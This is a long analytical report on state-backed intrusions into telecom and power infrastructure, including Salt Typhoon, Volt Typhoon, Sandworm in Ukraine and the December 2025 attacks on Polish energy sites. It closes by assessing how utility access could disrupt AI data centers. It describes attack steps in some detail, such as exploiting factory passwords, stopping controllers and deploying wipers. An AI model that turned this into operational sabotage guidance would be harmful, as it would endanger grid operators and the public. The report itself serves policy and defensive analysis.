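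The August 2025 advisory shows how close spying can be to disruption. It says the hackers targeted the large backbone routers of major carriers and were interested in changing configurations and routes, including by updating routing tables so that traffic passed through equipment they controlled. In February 2025, hackers who were probably from Salt Typhoon copied the configuration files of three devices at a Canadian carrier and altered at least one, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which also called the campaign espionage. No government has said publicly that Salt Typhoon cut off anyone's service, but the hackers had already made the kind of change that could do so. A lasting outage would be harder to cause, because operators would notice at once and start restoring the old settings.

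Lewis told the senators that Salt Typhoon probably had elements beyond espionage and that the hackers may have planted malicious code in telephone networks for a later attack, but gave no evidence of such code. The comparison with Volt Typhoon was also weak, because Lewis said that group had planted malicious code too, a claim Easterly had corrected at the House hearing in January 2024. However, an intruder with an administrator's password may not need malicious code to carry out an attack.

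US intelligence had recognized this before the intrusions into the carriers became public. Galante, a former US intelligence official, told a House committee that in 2023 the director of national intelligence had said that telecommunications firms offered openings for "intelligence collection, attack, or influence operations".

#### The stolen configuration files

Salt Typhoon's thefts outside the telephone companies are harder to classify. Between January 2023 and March 2024, the group stole 1,462 network configuration files from about 70 US government and infrastructure organizations in 12 sectors, including energy, according to ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’*. From March to December 2024, it was also inside the Army National Guard network of one unnamed state, where it took network diagrams, administrators' passwords and data on traffic with Guard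 networks in every other state and at least four territories. The Department of Homeland Security warned in a memo, quoted by Defense One (2025), that the passwords and diagrams could help the group break into those other networks. The group's theft of service members' personal information, reported in SecureWorld's *Salt Typhoon Breached U.S. Army National Guard, DHS Memo Reveals* (2025), is consistent with espionage.

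The configuration files that VOLTZITE took from pipeline companies could help an attacker stop a physical process. A router's configuration file mostly describes how a network connects and who may log in, which a spy needs to reach the next network. So the 1,462 files are weak evidence of preparation for sabotage, although a saboteur could use them too. If Volt Typhoon had taken the same files, investigators would probably have counted them as evidence of pre-positioning.

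### Data centers and the companies that carry their traffic

The reports most relevant to AI data centers appeared in June 2025. The NSA had determined that Comcast, a large internet provider, was probably a victim of Salt Typhoon, and CISA believed that Digital Realty might be one too, according to Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025). Digital Realty has more than 300 data centers in 25 countries, and its clients include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia.

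The evidence is thin, especially for Digital Realty. Two unnamed people described the finding on Comcast, and only one described the suspicion about Digital Realty. CISA and the NSA declined to comment, and neither company responded. The agencies' lists of victims did not always match. The sources didn't specify which of Digital Realty's systems the hackers might have entered. The company rents out space for other organizations' machines, so access to its office network would not by itself give an intruder access to its customers' servers.

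Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global, told Defense One that inside a data center the hackers could watch traffic between applications and storage, which doesn't normally cross the open internet and may have weaker protection. This fits the espionage reading, but a data center operator also manages power and cooling for its tenants. An intruder who reached those controls would look much more like Volt Typhoon, though nobody has reported that Salt Typhoon reached them.

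A report from the security company Recorded Future suggests one way uncertainty about Comcast could arise. It found that Salt Typhoon had broken into network devices at internet addresses owned by seven companies, including Comcast, MTN of South Africa and LG Uplus of South Korea. The devices probably belonged to the companies' clients, and Recorded Future did not say that the companies themselves were victims, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Group Hacks ‘Edge’ Devices in Ongoing Telecom Targeting* (2025). An investigator who starts from an address may therefore name the provider as the victim when the hackers are in a customer's router. The NSA may have had better evidence, but it has not published any.

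The evidence is firmer for an intrusion at a data center in Bellevue, Washington. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that Jeff Simon, T-Mobile's cybersecurity chief, and three colleagues went there in 2024 and cut the cable of a compromised system. They had spent months looking for suspicious activity, and T-Mobile largely avoided a wider breach. The hackers were in a telephone company's system that happened to be in a data center, so the case doesn't show that they wanted the data center itself.

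#### Chinese carriers in American data centers

In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China published an investigation it had opened in response to Salt Typhoon. Between 2019 and 2022, US regulators had denied or revoked the licenses of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The orders did not require these state-owned carriers to remove their equipment or leave American data centers, and all three stayed. The committee found that China Mobile alone had at least 143 active network assets in US facilities, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (2026).

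The committee also examined internet routing data from the days around the public disclosure of Salt Typhoon. China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to servers that the hackers had used. The committee argued that the carriers' remaining links could have helped keep those servers reachable. It said the routing evidence was not definitive and did not allege that China Mobile's US staff knew about the campaign. Outside experts and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare checked parts of the analysis.

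The figure of 192 is difficult to interpret without a comparison, because China Mobile is a very large network and may appear just as often in routes to harmless servers. The carriers rented their space openly, so their presence is not a foothold in the sense used for Volt Typhoon. Still, the committee found a risk that a search for hackers would miss, since authorized equipment doesn't trigger an alarm. China's embassy replied that the United States "overstretches" national security. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security expert, agreed with much of the report but told reporters that removing all such equipment would be like "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one".

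### A withheld warning and an unfinished eviction

In November 2026 Gallagher revealed that CISA had commissioned a June 2022 report on telephone networks and kept it from the public for four years. The report described "major structural vulnerabilities" and warned that foreign spies could break into US networks from anywhere in the world. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks.

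That may be too optimistic. One weakness described in the report was SS7, an old system phone companies use to exchange calls and messages. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not use it to get into US carriers, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. Basic rules could still have helped, because the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and, at one carrier, that single powerful account. But when Neuberger asked British officials whether their telecommunications rules would have prevented the intrusions, the officials said only that they would have found and contained the hackers faster.

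It is also unclear whether the hackers have gone. In December 2024 Neuberger would not say that any carrier had fully removed them. Six months later Rogers had "low confidence" that they were out, and one of Defense One's sources said lawyers at two major carriers had told security staff not to look for signs of them. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell was still trying to obtain Mandiant's security assessments of AT&T and Verizon, and complained that Mandiant had not handed them over. If the hackers remain, they could use the same access for something other than spying, and the evidence that they were spying in 2024 would not rule that out.

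### What moved officials to each reading

Officials had evidence of five kinds in both cases, but only some of it distinguishes a spy from a saboteur.

| Evidence | Salt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the access | Tracked phones and copied calls | Renewed passwords and mostly waited | Yes |
| Direction of movement | Toward particular people's communications | Toward control equipment | Yes |
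| Victims | Mainly carriers and government bodies | Utilities, transport operators and carriers | Only at utilities |
| Stolen diagrams, settings and passwords | Yes | Yes | Only if they show how to stop a physical process |
| Long stays and deleted logs | Yes | Yes | No |

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both broke into communications companies, so the choice of industry alone doesn't explain why they were read differently. Microsoft's first warning about Volt Typhoon, in May 2023, was that it could disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. Eighteen months later, officials described the Salt Typhoon hackers in American carriers as spies. Officials seem to have interpreted each group's ambiguous intrusions in light of its clearer ones. Because Volt Typhoon was also interested in water and power controls, its access to carriers looked like preparation for war. Salt Typhoon had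 tapped phones, so its theft of files from energy organizations looked like spying.

That is reasonable if each group has one task. It is riskier if the same hackers or contractors work for several customers, and the agencies linked the hackers who broke into the carriers to companies that supply both China's military and its civilian intelligence service.

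## When Russia and the United States held access to power grids

No government has traced an outage to Volt Typhoon, so its record can't show what usually follows a foothold in a utility. Russia and the United States have held similar access to other countries' power grids, and the outcome is known in some of those cases. Russian hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 and attacked Polish energy sites in 2025. Between those attacks, they entered American utilities but caused no known outage there. The United States reportedly prepared access in Iran and Russia but is not known to have used it against either country's grid. It may have used such access in Venezuela in January 2026.

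### Ukraine, December 2015

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut the power at three Ukrainian companies that distribute electricity to homes and businesses, causing the first publicly acknowledged power outages from a cyberattack. Up to 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing center. The first public figure, about 80,000 customers, came from only one of the companies.

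The intruders began studying the companies' control systems, unnoticed, about six months before they attacked all three within 30 minutes of one another, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*. They got in through emailed documents with hidden code, then stole passwords and logged in remotely. On the day of the attack, they opened the breakers through the companies' own control software. To make the repair harder, they used malware to wipe computers and corrupt the devices that dispatchers needed to close the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive to the substations and close them by hand. US agencies published no destructive code from Volt Typhoon's victims, but that is little comfort, because the attackers in Ukraine cut the power with a working login.

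It is unclear what triggered the outage. A month earlier, saboteurs in Ukraine had blown up the pylons that carried electricity to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, and some analysts saw the cyberattack as retaliation. That might explain the timing, but the hackers had already had access for about five months when the pylons fell, so Russia must have first wanted it for some other reason. It may have been spying, as some of the evidence that Buchanan and Cunningham cite suggests, or it may have wanted the option to attack and later found an occasion to use it.

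The Ukrainian companies didn't know about the intrusion, so Buchanan's dilemma never arose.

The group behind the attack, which researchers call Sandworm, belongs to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. It caused a second Ukrainian outage in December 2016, and Ukraine's cyber agency thwarted another attempt in April 2022, according to the Slovak security company ESET. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* recounts that later in 2022, Sandworm timed a power disruption to coincide with Russian missile strikes. Sandworm has repeatedly used its access to power companies, but in a country that Russia was already fighting.

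### American utilities, 2016–2018

In March 2018, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI announced that Russian government hackers had been targeting American energy companies and other infrastructure since at least March 2016. The security company Symantec had described much of the campaign six months earlier under the name Dragonfly. The hackers first broke into small suppliers and used the suppliers' email accounts and websites to steal passwords from the energy companies. Once inside, they looked for files about control systems, and in at least one case they viewed a control screen.

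US officials took the intrusions seriously but were less definite about their purpose than they later were about Volt Typhoon's. The 2018 alert described what the hackers did without concluding that they were preparing an attack. That July, a DHS official told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had hundreds of victims and had gotten far enough to throw switches. The department then clarified that they had entered the control system of only one very small generator, and that losing it would not have affected the wider grid. The agencies' account of Volt Typhoon likewise described a large campaign with a single confirmed entry into OT.

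No known outage followed. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three officers of Center 16, a signals intelligence unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The indictment alleged that the access would have let Russia disrupt or damage the computers whenever it chose, but did not show that anyone in Moscow had planned to do so.

Several reasons could explain why the hackers never used this access. They may have wanted only information, or Russia may have been waiting for a conflict with the United States that didn't come. Fear of American retaliation could also have held Russia back. Or the hackers may have lost their access when the warnings went out and companies changed their passwords. In that case they couldn't have cut the power even if they had intended to, so the outcome isn't evidence of Russian restraint.

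### Poland, December 29, 2025

On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a large combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company they seem to have picked because it was vulnerable. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber response team, called the attacks purely destructive and compared them to arson. Seven months later, the team revealed that the hackers had also attacked a smaller heat and power plant on the same day.

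The sites differ in how long the hackers had been inside and in what they achieved.

#### The wind and solar farms

Every farm had a FortiGate device, from the same product family as the firewall through which Volt Typhoon entered Littleton. Each device accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska noted that the industry often reuses accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen login could have given attackers access to several farms.

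From the FortiGate device, the hackers reached the substation that connects each farm to the grid, where much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto one type of controller, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on another type. They also reset the converters that link older equipment to the network and gave them unreachable addresses to slow repairs. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

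The hackers had changed settings on some of the farms' control-room computers on December 8 and had scanned some of the networks on Christmas Day. They may have broken in much earlier, but investigators could not date the first entry because the hackers erased the FortiGate devices' records on the day of the attack.

#### The large heating plant

The intrusion at the large plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, looks much like Volt Typhoon's work. Between March and May 2025, an intruder came in through the plant's FortiGate device and reached a domain controller. From there the intruder browsed other machines, most of which had "scada" in their names, and took screenshots. In the second half of July the intruder copied the whole password database, after which the activity stopped.

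An analyst who examined the plant that August would have found stolen passwords, signs of interest in control systems, and no further activity. The same findings led US agencies to conclude that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning, and at this plant that conclusion would probably have been correct. In November someone began logging in again. On December 29 the intruder tried to run DynoWiper, a program that destroys files, on computers across the network. The plant's security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started, and blocked a modified version later that day.

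CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both the summer and winter activity, though it thought the pattern suggested a single, patient intruder. If so, about nine months passed between the first entry and the attempted destruction. The plant's security software flagged a probable password theft during the earlier phase, but there is no sign that anyone at the plant recognized it as preparation for sabotage.

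#### The smaller heating plant

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, took much less time. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm, where the hackers took over a cellular router that the grid company used to communicate with the site. The router was on a private mobile network that was closed to the public internet but let any device on it contact any other. The hackers began scanning this network on December 18 and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. They used it to get into the plant's OT.

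They spent a week exploring. On December 29, starting at about 5:30 a.m., they switched several industrial controllers to "stop" and locked them with a new password. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The hackers were still in the network when the repairs began, and they left by destroying the controller they had come through.

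Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant during the attack, so the managers assumed an engineer had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected sabotage because it knew what was happening elsewhere that day. Its investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack through a private mobile network, and warns in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) that the same weak setup is common in Poland and probably in other countries.

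#### How close Poland came to a blackout

Officials have described the danger very differently. A senior minister said Poland had come "very close" to a blackout, while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the attack had been thwarted and the system was never at risk. In July 2026, the British government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

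The technical reports don't support that last figure. CERT Polska's nearly half a million customers are those who get heat from the large plant. CERT Polska found that the hackers could have interrupted generation at the wind and solar farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid. ESET found nothing in DynoWiper that could operate industrial equipment. Wiping the large plant's computers might still have interrupted its heating during snow and low temperatures, which would have been dangerous. But neither CERT Polska nor ESET established that the heating would have been interrupted.

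Nobody has identified an event in late December that triggered the attack, though its timing, in freezing weather just before New Year, suggests that the attackers wanted to cause hardship or alarm. Poland is a NATO member that supports Ukraine, and it was not at war with Russia. Many American analysts, including Lonergan and Poznansky, expect China to save Volt Typhoon's access for a crisis or war, but the attackers in Poland used similar access when there was no apparent crisis. Poland's allies responded with public blame and sanctions more than six months later. Their restraint fits Lindsay's observation that states seldom answer hackers with force, although an attack that left half a million people without heat would have tested that restraint more.

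### Which Russian group attacked Poland?

Evidence links the Polish attack to the Russian unit that US prosecutors blamed for the earlier intrusions into American utilities. CERT Polska traced the hijacked servers and routers that the attackers had used to reach their victims. The traffic between these devices closely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had linked to a group known as Static Tundra or Dragonfly, which is the FSB's Center 16.

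ESET, whose software had blocked DynoWiper, studied the malware instead and attributed it to the GRU's Sandworm with medium confidence. It found that DynoWiper resembled a wiper Sandworm had used in Ukraine. Both skip certain folders and save time by overwriting large files only in part, while overwriting small ones completely. The attackers also spread DynoWiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature for changing settings on every computer in an organization, as Sandworm often does. ESET acknowledged that Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by spying quietly or by disguising destruction as ransomware, which counts against the attribution.

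Dragos helped respond to one of the incidents. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, the company attributed the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, its term for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska had looked at the same similarities in the malware and thought them too general to identify anyone, but it could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part.

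The two sides agree more than the headlines suggested, because they mostly used different evidence to answer different questions: the routers to identify who broke in, and the wiper to identify who wrote it. ESET limited its claim to the malware and said it did not know how the attackers had gained access. It added that another group might have done the preparatory work, citing a 2025 case in which a group called UAC-0099 broke into Ukrainian targets and handed them over to Sandworm.

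On July 13, 2026, the British government and the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement both attributed the attack to Center 16. The Polish government welcomed the EU's statement the same day. The governments may have had intelligence that the companies lacked, but they published no technical argument. ESET had repeated its view of the wiper in a report that the Polish press covered in June (*Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*), so it remains unclear who wrote the wiper. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, and in June President Vladimir Putin called European accusations of sabotage baseless, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

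If the governments are right, a group that had spent about a decade entering energy companies without damaging them turned destructive in a single day. CERT Polska wrote that this was the first destructive act publicly attributed to the group. Before that day, an analyst who judged Center 16 by its record would have called it a spy service. If ESET's suggestion of a handover is right, one group broke in and another used that access to do damage, so the first group's record would not have helped predict the attack. Under either explanation, the fact that the intrusions in the United States ended without damage is weaker evidence of harmless intent than it seemed in 2018.

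### American access in Iran and Russia

The public knows about American footholds mostly from news reports that cite unnamed officials. Outsiders have no equivalent of CERT Polska's logs, so they can't check how deep the access went or whether it would have worked.

#### Nitro Zeus

In February 2016, The New York Times and a documentary, *Zero Days*, revealed Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, its communications and important parts of its power grid. The plan dated from the early years of the Obama administration and was meant for a war with Iran if diplomacy over its nuclear program failed. The preparations involved thousands of American military and intelligence personnel at times, and included placing implants in Iranian networks.

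The United States shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement. The event that would have triggered it never happened, so the access had no effect on the grid. It isn't publicly known whether Iran discovered the implants before the press did.

Nitro Zeus is the best-documented example of access prepared as a contingency. It supports Cary's reading of Volt Typhoon as an option for political leaders, and also the fear that such options might be used, because its planners expected to use theirs if war came.

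#### The 2019 implants in Russia

In June 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially disabling malware inside Russia's power grid. American hackers had been probing the grid since at least 2012 and had recently become much more aggressive. Officials described the change partly as preparation in case of a serious conflict and partly as a warning to Moscow after Russia's intrusions into US utilities and interference in American elections.

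President Trump denied the story and called it close to treason. But the newspaper wrote that National Security Council officials had raised no security objection to publishing it, which suggests that some of them didn't mind if Russia read it. The Kremlin's spokesman said that a cyberwar against Russia was hypothetically possible, and that Russian agencies were defending the economy against constant foreign attacks. Russia did not announce finding any implants.

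No known outage followed in Russia. If the United States meant the implants as a deterrent, the newspaper story made them public without revealing where they were. No one can say whether this changed Russian behavior, because Russia did not black out American cities either before 2019 or in the years that followed.

### Caracas, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said afterward that the city's lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command helped clear a path for the operation. Axios's *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) cites former officials who said the blackout had several signs of a military cyber operation. Another widely cited news report, based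 on unnamed sources, attributed the blackout to a cyberattack.

The physical evidence suggests that attacks on substations, rather than hacking, caused the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* collected videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, showing large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. Power engineers and military experts who reviewed them said the damage alone could account for the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security firm, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need hackers.

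Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that there was no widespread blackout. Power came back within minutes in a few areas, which would fit a cyberattack, and was off for a couple of hours in others, which fits physical damage better. Hackers may therefore have caused some short interruptions before or alongside the strikes, but the pattern of outages doesn't prove it. The Pentagon did not answer CyberScoop's questions, and no US agency had confirmed that a cyberattack cut the power.

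Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the RUSI commentary, judged that the United States "almost certainly" had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid, at least for intelligence. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, thought that finding the cyber targets had probably taken months. Both judgments are informed guesses. Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, said that someone who watches a grid's computers can learn where its single points of failure are. Planners could then use the same foothold to choose which substations pilots should hit, and it would have contributed to the blackout even if no one had sent a command through it. That possibility makes spying even harder to distinguish from sabotage. The maps that VOLTZITE stole from American utilities could also be used to choose targets for physical attacks.

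Of the countries discussed here, only Venezuela had a government that publicly accused its opponent of attacking the grid years in advance. In 2019 Maduro blamed a huge blackout on an American cyberattack. Most experts thought the cause was a fire that had destroyed transmission lines from the country's main dam, after years of poor maintenance. Maduro may have been wrong about 2019 but right to worry about such an attack. Still, a government that blames foreign hackers for every failure will have trouble recognizing a real intrusion or convincing others that one has happened.

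### China's accusation over its time center

On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and broadcasts China's standard time. Power grids, telephone networks, banks and the military use that signal to synchronize their equipment.

According to the ministry, the operation began in March 2022, when the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of mobile phone to steal data from the center's staff. From April 2023, the NSA used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024, the ministry said, the NSA deployed 42 hacking tools and tried to reach a high-precision timing system so that it could disrupt the system later. The ministry said it had stopped the operation, and did not claim that the time signal had failed.

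The United States has not confirmed any of this, and China's changing stories about Volt Typhoon are a reason to treat its claims with care. But the accusation is plausible, given what the United States reportedly did in Iran and Russia. As in the American case against Volt Typhoon, investigators found stolen passwords and movement toward a system that many others depend on, and inferred an intention to disrupt it.

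The inference is somewhat weaker for the time center than for a water utility. Satellite navigation and weapons depend on precise timing, so a spy could want to know how accurate China's clocks are. Stealing data from employees' phones is also ordinary espionage, though it could be a first step toward sabotage. Americans who think China reached its conclusion too quickly might consider whether they would accept the same evidence if the target were the clock in Colorado that keeps US standard time.

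### The case for getting in before a conflict

The American cases raise the question of whether a government is right to prepare such access in peacetime. One argument in favor is that cyberattacks take a long time to prepare. Montgomery estimated that finding cyber targets in Venezuela took months, compared with days for the physical ones, and the attackers in Ukraine needed about half a year. A president who waits for a crisis before asking for a cyber option may have only bombs available. A short, reversible outage would usually kill fewer people than an airstrike on the same substation, so having the option could make a war less destructive.

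Access can also be useful even if it is never used to disrupt anything. RUSI's commentary argues that the United States could use its footholds in Venezuela to follow political instability and economic negotiations after the raid, and that it would need those footholds if it had to return.

The record supports part of this argument. The attack on Poland's smaller heating plant suggests that crude disruption can take much less preparation. The hackers found the plant and stopped its turbine within 11 days, because the plant was connected to a carelessly run network and one device still had its factory password. But the operators quickly restarted the turbine, and no customer noticed. Months of access matter mainly for precise effects, as Buchanan argued.

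Access to a power grid also adds less as a conflict becomes more violent. RUSI notes that cyber operations are hard to scale and control, and that bombing offers more certainty once a military operation is under way. In Caracas, US forces appear to have physically attacked the substations whether or not hackers had already switched anything off. Leaders most need a cyber option in a confrontation short of war, when they want an effect they can reverse. That is also when the other side is most likely to find the foothold and misread it.

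Preparing access also makes it harder for a country to object when others do the same. The United States complained to China in Geneva about pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure, yet most of the systems named in the Nitro Zeus and Russian reports serve civilians. A narrower policy would limit preparation to military targets, such as air defenses. The United States would lose some options, because bases often draw power from the public grid, but it could ask other countries to follow the same rule. On the available evidence, the case for early access is reasonable for military systems and considerably weaker for a whole country's electricity supply.

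### How often do intruders use a foothold?

The table compares the cases. Entry dates are the earliest that investigators or reporters gave, so the actual periods of access may be longer.

| Case | Length of access | Trigger | Effect | Victim's reading beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 6 months | Unclear; perhaps the Crimea power cut | About 225,000 customers without power for hours | None; the victims had not noticed |
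| US utilities, 2016–2018 | Campaign of at least 18 months | None | No known outage | A serious threat, purpose uncertain |
| Poland, 2025 | From 11 days to about 9 months | None known | Farms lost remote control; one turbine stopped | None; one plant first blamed a contractor |
| Nitro Zeus, Iran | Years | Failure of nuclear talks, which did not happen | None known | Not known |
| Russia's grid, 2019 | Probing since at least 2012 | A serious conflict, which did not happen | None known | General suspicion of US hacking |
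| Caracas, 2026 | Probably months | The raid on January 3 | Local outages, at least partly from physical attack | Public accusations since 2019 |
| China's time center | About 2 years, according to China | None | None claimed | Preparation for sabotage |

Intruders certainly disrupted something in two of the seven cases, and possibly in one more. These cases are not a fair sample, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often states use their footholds.

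Blackouts attract investigators, so a foothold that causes one is more likely to be discovered than one that is never used, which may stay secret forever. As an invented example, suppose that states hold 1,000 footholds in foreign utilities and use 50 of them, or 5%. If the public hears about 90% of the used footholds but only 10% of the unused ones, it would know of 45 used footholds and 95 unused ones, and the apparent rate of use would be 32%. A true rate of 5% could easily produce a list like the one above.

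The opposite error is also possible, because some deliberate uses of access look like accidents. The incident at the smaller Polish plant would probably have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if CERT Polska had not known about the other attacks. In a country with a failing grid, such as Venezuela, a brief outage caused by hackers might never stand out from the others. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

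The result also depends on what counts as one foothold. The table treats the Polish attacks as one case, though they hit more than 30 sites. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of Volt Typhoon's victims, none of which is known to have suffered an outage from the intrusion. Attackers would seem to use their access rarely if every victim were counted separately, but fairly often when campaigns are counted. A utility manager needs the count by victim to judge the risk to one plant, while a government trying to predict what a rival will do needs the count by campaign.

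Intruders who have not used their access may still use it later. An intruder with a 5% chance of using a foothold in any given year would have about a 23% chance of using it at some point over five years. Volt Typhoon waited at least five years in some networks, which is some evidence against an early attack, but Nitro Zeus shows that planners can prepare access for a particular event and leave it unused until that event occurs.

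The most useful figure for Volt Typhoon would be the chance that China uses its access if a war over Taiwan begins. That chance could be high even if use in peacetime is very rare. Sandworm's attacks in Ukraine suggest that a state at war will use the access it has. But Ukraine could not threaten Russia's power supply the way the United States could threaten China's, and no two countries with that much access to each other's grids are known to have fought a war.

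## What an intruder in a utility could do to an AI data center

A hacker who controls part of a power company could cut the supply to an AI data center without entering the site's computers. Backup systems usually carry a site through a short outage, and if they fail, the owner loses some hours of work. Destroying equipment that takes years to replace would cost the owner thousands of times more, but a hacker is much less likely to manage that with remote access alone.

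### What keeps the chips running

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory estimated the power needs of 11 leading AI sites in the United States and China. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, they estimated that Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, needs 751 megawatts (MW) to run the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. At that ratio, a site with 100,000 processors would draw about 160 MW.

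At the substation that supplies a site, breakers can disconnect a faulty line, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can distribute. Large sites usually have more than one main transformer, so a single failure may stop only part of the computing. Crews can often reclose a breaker within hours, but manufacturers build large transformers to order. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, many critical data center components were on back order for several years.

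An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) powers a data center through the first moments of an outage. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the common designs. Most UPSs switch to batteries as soon as the voltage drops, and the batteries last just long enough for generators to start. Others store energy in a spinning flywheel until a diesel engine takes over. The generators can run for as long as fuel is delivered. A site that only trains models may have fewer generators, because its owner can tolerate an interruption better than a bank can.

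Cooling has to work continuously too. Server racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and if the pumps stop, the chips soon slow down or shut down. Some sites cool by evaporation and need a steady supply of water, while others recirculate the same water and need only occasional refills. Help Net Security reports that Project Rainier uses an estimated 458,000 liters but does not say over what period, so we can't tell from that figure how long the site would last without its water company. An intruder in that company could stop the flow to the site. The pumps, valves and chillers inside belong to the data center, so an intruder would need a separate break-in to tamper with server-room cooling, as US agencies described in February 2024.

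If a data center lost its fiber links, it would be cut off from its users and engineers, and any AI service it runs would stop at once. A training run within a single site could continue if its data were already there, but a run spread over several sites could not. The intrusions at network operators are therefore more useful for sabotage against AI services than against most training runs.

Some owners build their own power plants. Harris and Harris argue that developers could quickly set up 3,000 to 5,000 MW of gas turbines at one site if regulators allowed it, though they add that turbines are sold out. They cite the turbines that helped xAI open its Memphis data center in record time. A data center with its own gas plant depends on a pipeline instead of a substation, and VOLTZITE has broken into pipeline companies too. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated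 Attacks* (2026) describes another weakness at sites that combine batteries and solar panels into a small local grid. Such a grid stays stable only if its electronic converters receive correct measurements and control signals, and an attacker could target either.

### The Virginia fault of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the densest clusters of data centers in the world. The line's automatic controls kept trying to reconnect it, as they normally do because many faults clear by themselves, but this fault was permanent. Local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

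About 1,500 MW of load then left the grid, all of it from data centers. The data centers had switched themselves to backup power, and NERC found that no utility equipment had disconnected any of the load. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the loss was spread over roughly 25 to 30 substations.

Most of the load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC traced this to a protection scheme that counts dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switches the data center to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Nobody had coordinated these settings with the line's automatic reconnection attempts.

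For the data centers, backup power worked as intended. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for Amazon's data centers, wrote in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a site in this situation "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". An intruder who opened a breaker at a nearby substation might have no more effect than the lightning device did, and the owners would only have to burn some diesel.

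In Virginia, the grid was back to normal within two minutes, and the sites could reconnect whenever their staff were ready. An intruder who kept the grid down for days would make data centers depend on their generators and fuel deliveries, and some sites would probably fail. NERC did not say how many of the Virginia data centers ran AI training, so the event is only indirect evidence about sites with less backup power.

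### What an outage would cost

Suppose the power goes out at a site training a model on 100,000 chips, and the backup power fails. The site saves a copy of the training run, called a checkpoint, every hour, and restarting from one takes three hours. An outage at a random moment wipes out half an hour of work on average, so each chip loses 3.5 hours including the restart. Across all the chips, that is 350,000 chip-hours, or about $1 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

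If an intruder ruined a transformer that feeds half the site and the owner waited two years for a replacement, 50,000 chips would stand idle for 17,520 hours. That would be a loss of 876 million chip-hours, or about $2.6 billion.

| Event | Chip-hours lost | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|
| One brief outage | 350,000 | About $1 million |
| An outage lasting a full day | 2.75 million | About $8 million |
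| One brief outage every day for 30 days | 10.5 million | About $32 million |
| Half the site idle for three months | 110 million | About $330 million |
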